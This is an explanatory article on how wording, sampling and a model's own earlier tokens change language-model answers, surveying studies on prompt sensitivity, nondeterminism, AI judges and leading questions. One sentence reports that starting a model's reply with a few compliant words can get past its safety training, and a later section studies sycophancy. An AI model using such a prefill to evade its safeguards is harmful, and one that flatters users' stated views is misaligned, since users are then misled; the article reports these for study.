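# How wording changes a language model's answer, and why its first answer is hard to revise

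## How a model produces an answer, and where it can vary

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes which words are likely to come next, and it writes an answer by repeating that step many times. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. Their answers depend on the question, but also on things that should matter much less, such as its exact phrasing or a remark the model made a few lines earlier. Researchers call the effect of phrasing prompt sensitivity. The effect of the model's own earlier output has several names, the most general of which is path dependence.

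In early 2026, two colleagues building software on OpenAI's models wanted to know whether their program could make a model reason for longer before replying. One asked ChatGPT and got the answer that this was impossible. The other asked ChatGPT essentially the same question in a separate session and got the answer that it was possible if the program used the Responses API, OpenAI's interface for developers. The second answer was correct. OpenAI documents a setting for reasoning effort, with values from "none" to "max" depending on the model. Neither colleague knew why the answers differed. The cause might have been the phrasing, the personal instructions saved in each account, the earlier conversation in one of the sessions, or chance, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

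### From prompt to answer

A model handles text in units called tokens. *Context Collapse* (2026) defines a token as a discrete unit of text, typically a word, part of a word or a single character, so that "understand" might reach the model as "un", "der" and "stand". It defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of such tokens. The chain rule of probability splits that distribution into steps, and for a question and its answer the result is:

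P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability of an answer is the product, over every position t, of P(token t | prompt, earlier tokens), where the upright bar means "given". Bryn Mawr College's *20 LLMs* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes the matching procedure as a loop that computes the probabilities of the next token from all the text so far, draws one token, adds it to the text, and starts again. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next. The loop has no step that deletes tokens. If the first token is poor, the model can write a correction later, but the poor token remains in the input to every later step.

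A model's context is all the text it reads at a given step. Early language models had very short contexts. An n-gram model predicted each token from only the few tokens just before it, so an opening word soon dropped out of the calculation. A present-day model can use its whole context at once, so it can stay on topic over many pages, and its first word can still directly affect its last paragraph.

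Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe a single step. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the lists through a stack of processing layers. In these layers, each position can take in information from earlier positions but not later ones. The model then uses the numbers at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Two phrasings of one question are different inputs, because nothing in this procedure first extracts the question's meaning and discards its phrasing. If they lead to the same probabilities, it is because training happened to produce that result.

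Once the software has the probabilities, it must pick a token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Slides from the University of Washington's 2026 course *Large Language Models* illustrate both with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France". Unrestricted sampling, which occasionally picks one of the many thousands of very improbable tokens, continues with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Practical systems use methods between these two. Some sample only from the k most likely tokens, or only from the top tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability.

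Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If s(w) is the model's score for token w and T is the temperature, then:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over every token w′ in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower values exaggerate the differences between tokens and higher values flatten them. A token four times as likely as its rival at T = 1 becomes sixteen times as likely at T = 0.5, and only twice as likely at T = 2. As T approaches zero the draw turns into greedy decoding.

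A chat uses the same loop. At every turn, the software gives the model the transcript so far, which includes any standing instructions from the provider or the user's account, the user's messages, and the model's own replies, with markers that show who wrote what. The model processes all of it again each time. It has no private record of why it produced its earlier replies, which are just more text in the context.

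Before giving a final answer, reasoning models write a reasoning trace, in which they work through the problem step by step. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The model generates these tokens with the same loop as any other text, and they fill up its context in the same way. Users see at most a summary of the trace, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. In the setup described there, the software discards the trace at the end of the turn but keeps the visible messages, so at the next turn the model can read its earlier conclusion but not the working that led to it.

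### Chance, wording and history

The answer to a question can vary at three points in this process. The most obvious is sampling, where the software may draw different tokens from identical probabilities. The resulting differences between answers to an identical prompt are called run-to-run variation. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but small numerical differences in the computation can still make two runs diverge.

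Wording affects the probabilities themselves, before any token is sampled. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output changes when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. Liu and Chu use a narrower definition that can be calculated, the difference between the log probabilities that a particular next token receives under two prompts with the same meaning. The closer the difference is to zero, the less sensitive the model. This measure captures shifts in the probabilities even when the printed answer stays the same, and random sampling doesn't affect it.

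A model should answer differently when a change in wording changes the meaning of the question. For example, someone who asks about a drug's risks should get a different answer from someone who asks about its benefits. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), a study of medical models, therefore considers only variations that preserve meaning, where the model should give the same answer but does not. In practice, it is hard to separate these from variations that change the meaning, because few rewordings are perfectly neutral.

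*When Stability Fails* (2026) shows why the effect of wording needs to be separated from chance, and why that is difficult. The study gave models a fixed table of differential expression, which records how gene activity differs between conditions, and asked for a ranked list of the top 20 genes. Two similar prompts, applied to the same set of borderline genes, produced lists that overlapped almost completely for some models and hardly at all for others. The lists differed even where each prompt gave very stable results over repeated runs. A user who had tested only one of the prompts would have seen the same list each time and might well have taken it for the model's settled answer. The study acknowledges that the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the difference between the lists may reflect a difference in the tasks themselves.

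History is everything in the context when the model produces a given token, and the most important part here is the model's own output. Path dependence is the dependence of later output on what the model happened to say earlier, beyond what the question warrants. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) takes the term from work on human thinking, where early thoughts constrain later ones, and applies it to the opening tokens of a model's reasoning. It allows that path dependence can be benign as well as malignant, since a good start also tends to carry through. Coherent writing requires some dependence on earlier text. An explanation should fit the verdict it explains, and a story should keep the same name for its hero. Dependence becomes a problem when the model could almost as easily have said something different earlier, but continues as if what it said were established.

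In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) isolated the effect of conversation history. Armstrong asked a model a yes/no question such as "Is chess a sport?", inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and then asked a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two versions of the conversation differed only in that one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from it. Across 22 models with publicly available weights and 3,600 ordered pairs of questions, the inserted reply shifted the odds of the second answer, towards the same word for some pairs and towards the opposite word for others. Neither the user's messages nor the system prompt included an instruction to be consistent.

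This effect may not all be path dependence in the strict sense. In the main version of the experiment, the model played a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Someone who calls chess a sport may really be more inclined to call it demanding, so the first reply is some legitimate evidence about the person the model is imitating. As a check, Armstrong also ran the test with an ordinary assistant prompt, which is closer to the situation of someone who wants a correct answer.

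### A small push and a strong commitment

Chance, wording and history do the most damage when they combine. In an invented example, a user asks a yes/no question, and the model's first word is "Yes" with probability 55% and "No" with probability 45%. The explanation that follows supports the first word 97% of the time, whichever word it is. The user then rephrases the question without changing its meaning, and the probability of "Yes" falls from 55% to 45%. By the factorisation, the probability of each kind of answer is the probability of its first word multiplied by the probability of the explanation given that word.

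| Answer | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", with a case for yes | 53.35% | 43.65% |
| "No", with a case for no | 43.65% | 53.35% |
| "Yes", with a case for no | 1.65% | 1.35% |
| "No", with a case for yes | 1.35% | 1.65% |

The change in wording moved one probability by ten points, which reversed the most likely first word. Because the explanation almost always follows that word, the most likely argument reversed too. A reader of either answer sees a verdict with several paragraphs of support, which don't show that "yes" and "no" were almost equally likely. Because of this commitment to the first word, the explanation contradicts it in only 3% of answers. If the explanation instead argued for "yes" 55% of the time regardless of the first word, the two would contradict each other in 49.5% of answers under the original wording, and the uncertainty would be hard to miss.

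The effect of the rewording depends on temperature. When the model samples from the probabilities as given, the rewording changes the expected verdict in ten conversations out of a hundred. Greedy decoding removes chance and makes the answers perfectly repeatable, but the slight difference in phrasing then changes the answer every time, from "Yes" with the original wording to "No" with the new one.

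A single disagreement, like the one between the two colleagues, is little evidence that wording matters. In this example, two people who sample answers to the identical prompt will get opposite first words 49.5% of the time. If one of them uses the new wording, the figure rises to 50.5%. Detecting the effect of the wording would take roughly 400 runs of each version at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Any claim about wording therefore needs run-to-run variation as its baseline.

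The 97% figure is made up, but there is good evidence that real answers can depend on how they begin. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) cites a finding by Yeom and colleagues that models commit to an answer at the first token they generate. It also cites work by Wang and Zhou, who took each of the most probable first tokens in turn and let the model continue greedily from there. Some of these continuations contained reasoning that ordinary greedy decoding had missed. The opening also matters for security. The same review cites Qi and colleagues, who report that starting the model's answer with a few words of a compliant reply can be enough to get past its safety training.

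A token can be decisive without stating a verdict. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that first tokens such as "First" and "Okay" are associated with reasoning of different lengths, though they don't explicitly refer to length, and that their influence lasts beyond the early text that follows them. In a reasoning model, the counterpart of the invented "Yes" may also come early in the trace, before the user sees anything.

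*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) uses the term "forking token" for a token choice that substantially affects everything after it, and gives three examples from school-level arithmetic problems. The examples come from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model by current standards, under greedy decoding. In one problem, the model wrote "There are 4 friends" and a comma, then left the birthday host out of its solution. When the researchers damped the model's internal preference for common tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host, and reached the right answer. The study offers these three hand-picked cases only as illustrations, and they cannot show how often a single token decides the outcome. In all three, the unmodified model had ranked the better token second or third.

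## How much answers change between runs and between wordings

Even at temperature zero, the same prompt often produces different texts. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI lab Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting to Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly available weights. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

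### Why temperature zero does not give identical text

Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for each token.

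In ordinary text generation, the order of the additions changes with how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. A server processes requests from many people together in batches, and the fastest way to organise the sums depends on the size of the batch. With a large batch, each processor core can take a whole sum, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. Many engineers blamed the varying order on graphics processors, which do many additions at once and may finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines found that this is not the cause, because the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on the same data, gave exactly the same result every time.

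The researchers then rewrote the relevant routines so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the new routines and 26 seconds with the standard software.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they can change which token greedy decoding picks only where the two best tokens have almost the same score. Once one token differs, the model chooses later tokens from a different context, so the texts can diverge further. The 80 different texts still contain fewer than 80 different answers. For example, some say Feynman was born in Queens and others say New York City, and both are correct because Queens is part of New York City.

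### How often the answer itself changes

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and collected five answers to each question. The six larger models chose the same letter all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions. The two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did so on only 35% and 45%. The larger models also answered at least 93% of the questions correctly, so most of the questions were easy for them.

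Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, used questions without an agreed right answer. In each prompt, a person or animal is in little danger while an object is about to be damaged, and the model must say which it would deal with first. In one, a Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water and an e-book reader has just fallen in. Each model answered all 285 prompts in four separate conversations. For comparison, the researchers also wrote ten prompts with two objects and no living subject, and ten in which the person or animal was in real danger. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a model did not change its choice across the four runs.

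| Model | Low-risk person or animal against a vulnerable object | Two objects | Person or animal in real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 65 | 100 | 100 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62 | 100 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31 | 100 | 90 |
| dots3-note-prev | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| MiniMax M3 | 25 | 70 | 100 |

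These figures are for each model's lowest thinking setting. MiniMax M3 gave both answers to three quarters of the main prompts, even though the wording stayed the same between runs. Most of the models were nearly always consistent on the comparison prompts, but ten prompts are too few for exact rates. Run-to-run variation therefore depends heavily on the question, and a model that is consistent on clear cases may give either answer about equally often on a contestable one. Settings also affect variation. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B and dots3-note-prev on their own machines at temperature 1, which allows much more variation than temperature zero.

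### Separating chance from wording

The law of total variance separates run-to-run variation from the effect of wording. Let Y be 1 if the model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no", and let W be the wording, drawn at random from a set of paraphrases. Then:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | W)] + Var(E[Y | W])

The first term is the average variance between runs of the same wording, which is chance. The second is the variance between the average answers to the different wordings, which is the effect of wording. In an invented example, five paraphrases of a question get "yes" with these probabilities:

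| Paraphrase | P("yes") = p | Variance between runs, p(1 − p) | Squared distance from the mean, (p − 0.7)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.158 | 0.052 |

The total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, of which 0.158 comes from chance and 0.052 from wording. Wording accounts for only a quarter of the variance, but anyone who uses the fourth paraphrase will usually get the answer "no".

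The same numbers can be expressed as rates of agreement. Two runs of the same paraphrase agree 68.4% of the time on average. If each run uses a paraphrase drawn at random, they agree 58% of the time. The difference, 10.4 percentage points, is exactly twice the variance due to wording. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of models that grade text, uses this kind of difference as its main measure. It takes a model's agreement across two wordings minus its agreement with itself on an identical prompt.

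As in the earlier yes/no example, greedy decoding removes chance but makes wording matter more. Paraphrase 4 always gets "no" and the others always get "yes", so the variance due to wording rises from 0.052 to 0.16.

Researchers estimate the probabilities from a limited number of runs, which makes wording look more important than it is. With ten runs of each paraphrase in the example, chance would add about 0.013 on average to the apparent variance between wordings. With one run of each, it would add about 0.126, more than twice the true effect. Many studies of prompt sensitivity run each wording only once. The problem is smaller at temperature zero, but as the Feynman test shows, it doesn't go away entirely.

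Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, add a third term for differences in what the user wants. In one of their requests, a user asks how long a delivery route in San Francisco will take. Changing the number of stops should change the answer, while rephrasing the request should not. They had a model rephrase each request by translating it through two other languages and back into English. They then split the variance of the answers into three shares that add up to one, for purpose, phrasing and the remaining variation between runs. A model that always answered "two hours" would have no prompt sensitivity, but its purpose share would also be zero, which would show that it ignored changes in what the user wanted.

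### Measurements of rewording

Early studies reported very large effects. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, a method for measuring how much a model's accuracy varies across equivalent prompt formats. They changed features such as capital letters, spacing and the numbering of options, and found that scores varied widely in both small and large models. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a swing of up to 76 percentage points from formatting alone. In 2024, a large study by Mizrahi and colleagues found that paraphrasing the instructions could reverse the ranking of two models on the same test. They recommended that evaluators routinely use several prompts.

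Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent study, *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They tested 23 models, from about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero on three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects; SQuAD, which asks for a phrase from a given passage; and AMEGA, which scores free-form answers about medical cases. A language model rewrote each item twice, once with synonyms and once with the same words in a different grammatical structure, such as the passive instead of the active.

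Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and changing the grammar lowered it by 1.6. On SQuAD, where the score measures overlap with the correct phrase, the same changes lowered scores by 3.4 and 2.7 points respectively. On AMEGA, they lowered scores by 1.25 and 0.54 points out of 50. Chance would raise some scores and lower others, so it cannot explain the drop on MMLU, which was highly significant for 22 of the 23 models.

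The synonyms are a bigger problem. The rewriting model had been instructed to keep technical terms, but it sometimes replaced them. One MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and a wrong option, "Expectancy-value", became "Anticipation-benefit". These are names of theories, and a student who knew them well might also fail to recognize the new versions. An unknown part of the 7.7-point loss must therefore come from questions that had become harder or unclear. The grammatical changes kept the original words, so the 1.6-point loss is probably closer to the effect of wording alone.

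*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) makes stronger claims on weaker evidence. According to its abstract, rewording can alter clinical advice and adversarial prompts can lead to incorrect doses. The experiment used 100 questions from a medical examination benchmark and five models that were old by 2026, including GPT-3.5 and BioBERT. The paper's conclusion refers to the share of valid responses as accuracy. This share was between 98% and 99% with the original questions, about 96% with synonyms, and between 93% and 95% with changes of structure. On 100 questions, the larger fall amounts to about five responses. Some of the replacements also changed the meaning, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation", which means listening to the sounds of the body. The paper shows a wrong diagnosis after a rewording, but only in a single worked example, which doesn't show how common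 such errors are.

The LSAT study found that changing the instructions given with a question had almost no effect. Ku tested models with no special instructions, with the role of an expert tutor and a prescribed method, and with an instruction to reply with a single letter. On the 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.7%, 97.7% and 97.9%. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, an equivalence test showed that every difference was smaller than two percentage points, overall and in each section of the exam. These results are limited because the models scored so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference to appear, and because Ku did not reword the questions themselves.

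In the same study, an instruction that seemed to help on a small set of questions made almost no difference on a larger one. On 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53% with no instructions and 70% when told to reply with a letter, a statistically significant difference. On the 1,037 questions, the scores were 63.2% and 62.7%.

In their study of people, animals and objects, Li and colleagues paraphrased the model's own earlier replies but left the user's question unchanged. They took 96 conversations in which the model had already assessed the risks correctly, paraphrased those assessments, and had the model continue each conversation four times. Qwen3.5-27B chose the object in 39.8% of cases with the original text and 38.8% with the paraphrase, a difference of four continuations out of 384. For dots3-note-prev, the figure fell from 97.1% to 91.4%. That 5.7-point drop is not negligible,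 but it is much smaller than the fall to 81.5% when the researchers removed the conclusions about risk.

### Whether larger and reasoning models are steadier

Model size has no consistent effect. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, larger models' scores fell less on SQuAD and AMEGA when words were replaced with synonyms, but fell more on MMLU, where the correlation between size and loss was 0.84. This is partly because MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%, and a model already near that level can't fall much further. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% and lost 0.9 points. Every model that scored above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and there was little sign that the largest of these did better or worse than the rest.

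Bellibatlu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On a true-or-false task, rewording lowered agreement by 6.0 percentage points for the 8-billion model, 4.2 for the 14-billion model and 4.4 for the 32-billion model. On a task about the relevance of a passage, the 14-billion model was the steadiest. Kunievsky and Evans found that purpose explained a greater share of the variation in larger models' answers, but the difference was often modest and did not hold in every domain. The larger models were also slightly more sensitive to phrasing.

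In the LSAT results, writing a reasoning trace was evidently not enough to keep a model's answers steady. The six larger models and the two small ones all reason before answering. The larger models were steady, but the small ones, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and wrote traces in the same format, changed their answers on most questions. Ku switched off reasoning in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 to measure the effect on accuracy, so that experiment doesn't show whether the models would have become more sensitive to the prompt.

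Li and colleagues compared run-to-run variation more directly. They ran eight models with more and with less reasoning on eight scenes in which models often put the person or animal first. More reasoning made four of the models more consistent. Kimi K3 made the same choice in all four runs in 75% of cases, up from 37.5%, and MiniMax M3 did so in 62.5%, up from about 31%. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed the same, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-27B and dots3-note-prev became slightly less consistent. Each percentage is based on only 16 cases. More reasoning seems to make some models more consistent between runs, but not all, and this comparison did not test rewording the question.

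### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier reports came from how benchmarks automatically score answers. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", a program that compares words gives only half credit. Other programs compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options instead of checking a written answer. This can go wrong if the prompt leads the model to begin its reply with a phrase such as "I have chosen option". In both cases, a new prompt may lower the score by changing the form of the answer, even though the model has made the same choice.

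The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They scored the replies both with each benchmark's traditional method and with a second language model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and checked whether the reply matched the answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under traditional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the second model did the scoring, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

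Rankings also became steadier. For the four models the researchers scored both ways on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical order. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On the mathematics benchmark, the traditional program already recognised equivalent expressions, and the two methods gave almost the same result. This supports the explanation because better matching removed the problem without an AI judge.

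Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. If a new template makes the model lose ten questions and gain ten others, its score stays the same. Hua and colleagues had human annotators mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under every template. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, the figure was 86%, so about one question in seven was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though average accuracy barely varied. On GPQA Diamond, the figure was 52%.

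These percentages measure only indirectly how often an answer changes. A single odd result among 12 makes a question count as unstable, so the model looks less stable than it would in a comparison of two prompts. But a model that gives different wrong answers under two templates counts as stable. The GPQA Diamond figure comes from a small 2024 model answering questions that were hard for it. It is evidence that wording matters most where a model is unsure, but it is a poor guide to the rate for a leading model in late 2026.

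### Whether AI judges are steady themselves

Replacing a matching program with a judge may only move the problem to the judge if its verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 models as judges on 880 items with human labels. Each judge received every item four times, twice with each of two instructions. For example, one instruction was "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other was "Is the following statement accurate?", and both required a yes or no answer. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero. The table shows how much less a judge agreed with itself when the wording changed than when the prompt was identical.

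| Task | Possible answers | Average loss of agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Choose the better of two replies | A or B | 4.5 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

The researchers had set two percentage points as the smallest loss of practical interest. After accounting for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike, they could establish a loss above that threshold only for coherence and truth. The coherence loss was large in part because judges used a five-point scale, on which a rating can easily move from 3 to 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high and low, the coherence loss fell to 7.4 percentage points.

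On this measure, variation between runs can make a judge look less sensitive to wording than it is. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 0.2 points of agreement on coherence when the wording changed, but it agreed with itself on just 63% of identical prompts, which left little agreement for rewording to reduce. The averages in the table therefore leave out cases in which a judge's agreement with itself was below 90%. In another test, the researchers ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program that sent the items in groups of 50. On the question of truth, its agreement with itself fell from 100% to 91%, and the apparent drop in agreement from rewording shrank from 4.4 points to 1.0.

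No one has independently checked that the paired instructions are equivalent. This matters because one instruction in an earlier version of the benchmark reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", and the researchers withdrew that version. They published all the instructions for the new version, and an automatic check confirmed that paired instructions specify the same set of answers in the same direction. Some readers may still see a slight difference between "factually correct" and "accurate".

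These results do not refute the objection about scoring. The judges in *JudgeSense* had to decide whether a statement was true, whereas the judges used by Hua and colleagues were given the correct answer and only had to check whether a response matched it. That is an easier task, and their verdicts agreed closely with the human annotators'. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also made hardly any difference. But Hua and colleagues did not test paraphrases of the judge's instructions.

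Subasic, Levert and colleagues at Upwork come closer to that missing test in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They gave five models five wordings of each judging instruction, across 12 datasets, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five runs of the same prompt at almost zero temperature gave 0.89. With different wordings, the average was 0.24 according to the paper's text and 0.40 according to its main table. Human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

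One task was to rate an answer's correctness against a reference answer. The average on this task was 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B, so even with the correct answer provided, some judges' ratings depended heavily on the wording and others' very little. On one dataset of this kind, the choice of wording changed which of four models ranked first. However, the ratings were on a scale from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than the match or mismatch in the study by Hua and colleagues. The wordings were also not perfectly equivalent. When annotators rated how far two instructions asked for the same task, the average was 76 out of 100.

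Rewording the instruction again changed individual verdicts but had little effect on overall results. On the three datasets with public human ratings, Subasic and colleagues found that verdicts under the original instruction correlated with those ratings almost as well as verdicts under the best paraphrase, with differences of at most 0.02. A researcher who looked only at these correlations would have missed the changes in individual verdicts.

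### What remains of prompt sensitivity

The objection about scoring undermines the most dramatic early figures. Gemma-2's 65-point swing in accuracy, for example, arose mostly because a program failed to recognise answers that a person reading the replies would have recognised. The objection applies much less to the results of Kostić and colleagues on MMLU, because the models had to answer in the same format before and after the rewording. The main doubt about those results is whether the synonyms kept the meaning.

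The best available estimate for a plain factual question comes from the truth task in *JudgeSense*. The task allows only two answers, so a rephrased reply cannot be mistaken for a changed verdict, and the estimate subtracts how often each model disagrees with itself when the wording stays the same. A small change of wording produced about six additional disagreements per hundred statements, averaged across models. The figure was 11.4 for Llama 3 8B and 1.6 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The risk is probably higher for questions a model finds difficult, because the average includes many statements on which a model's answer was never in doubt.

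## Phrasings that suggest an answer

The rewordings described so far were meant not to hint at an answer, but people often phrase questions in ways that show what they already believe or hope to hear. "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and "Is it possible to freeze cooked rice?" mean the same thing and reveal nothing about the person asking, so if a model answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other, one answer is wrong. "Should I call my cat Willow?" and "I love the name Willow. Should I call my cat that?" are different, because the second includes the owner's taste, which is a good reason to choose a name. A model can reasonably give a lukewarm answer to the first and say "yes" to the second.

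Someone's belief about a fact is usually much weaker evidence than someone's taste in names. Bayes' rule gives its weight:

new odds = old odds × P(the asker believes the claim | it is true) / P(the asker believes the claim | it is false)

Suppose people are twice as likely to believe a certain kind of claim when it is true as when it is false. If a user hints that they believe such a claim, a model that gave it a 50% chance should raise that to 67%, but a model that gave it a 1% chance should raise that only to about 2%. A hint can reasonably decide a close question, but it is a poor reason to reverse an answer for which the model had strong grounds. The same holds when a question takes the answer for granted. A good reply to "Why is it dangerous to freeze cooked rice?" corrects the assumption that it is dangerous.

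### Questions that ask for agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions in four ways to look for excessive agreement in models' answers. The examples here are invented.

| Rewording of "Is this bridge safe?" | Example |
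|---|---|
| Synonym | Is this bridge secure? |
| Antonym | Is this bridge dangerous? |
| Request for agreement | This bridge is safe, isn't it? |
| Stronger request for agreement | This bridge is obviously safe, don't you agree? |

Many of the open-source and commercial models tested said "yes" more often when the question asked for agreement. Antonyms were especially likely to make their answers inconsistent. Some of these tendencies existed before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and post-training did not fully remove them. In an earlier study, *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before and after rewording. They found that adding a few example questions and answers to the prompt reduced the inconsistency.

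Requests for agreement had more complicated effects in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026). Parikh asked 106 models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or whether to rent or buy a home. Each decision had two defensible options. Parikh asked about each option separately, so that a model's preference between them cancels out in the average, and the models had to reply with only "yes" or "no". The table gives the average percentage of "yes" answers.

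| Form of the question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Willow the better choice?", with only Willow named | 48 | 41 | 68 |
| The same question, with both names given | 31 | 29 | 59 |
| "Should I go with Willow?" | 71 | 54 | 75 |

In all three forms, nearly every model agreed more with the hesitant user than with the confident one. Part of the difference may arise because "Willow is the better choice, maybe?" can mean "Might Willow be better?", and a model can correctly say "yes" to that for both names. The third form leaves less room for this reading, and its gap between "maybe?" and "right?" was 21 points, compared with 27 and 30 in the other two.

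Adding "right?" raises agreement in some models and lowers it in others. In the first form of the question, it raised agreement by 4 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for Claude 3 Haiku, both old models, but lowered it by 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In five of the six model families that Parikh followed over time, the newest releases agreed less when the user added "right?". Takayama and colleagues' finding that requests for agreement produce more "yes" answers therefore doesn't hold for every current model. The effect also depends on the neutral question used for comparison. When that question was "Should I go with Willow?", adding "right?" lowered agreement in both old and new models.

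When Parikh removed the tag and stated the preference openly, as in "I've settled on Willow. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Compared with the neutral case, GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user wrote "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had settled on the option. Newer models seem to react to the form of the request. If they had learned to discount the wishes of users who seek agreement, they should resist both phrasings, since both reveal what the user wants.

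Parikh's questions have no correct answers, so the results don't show how often a leading question turns a correct factual answer into a wrong one. Replies that began with "no" are also ambiguous. A human coder read about half of the longer ones as refusals to choose or as "it depends".

### Asking the opposite question

Asking a model two questions with opposite meanings can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. If the model answers "yes" to both "Is X safe?" and "Is X unsafe?", at least one answer is wrong. Two "no" answers also contradict each other if "unsafe" just means "not safe". Two "no" answers can both be correct when the opposites have a middle ground, as "hot" and "cold" do.

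A single contradiction may still be due to chance, but the rates of "yes" over many runs separate indecision from an effect of wording. Let a be the rate for "Is X safe?" and u the rate for "Is X unsafe?". Then:

lean towards "safe" = a − u

bias towards "yes" = a + u − 1

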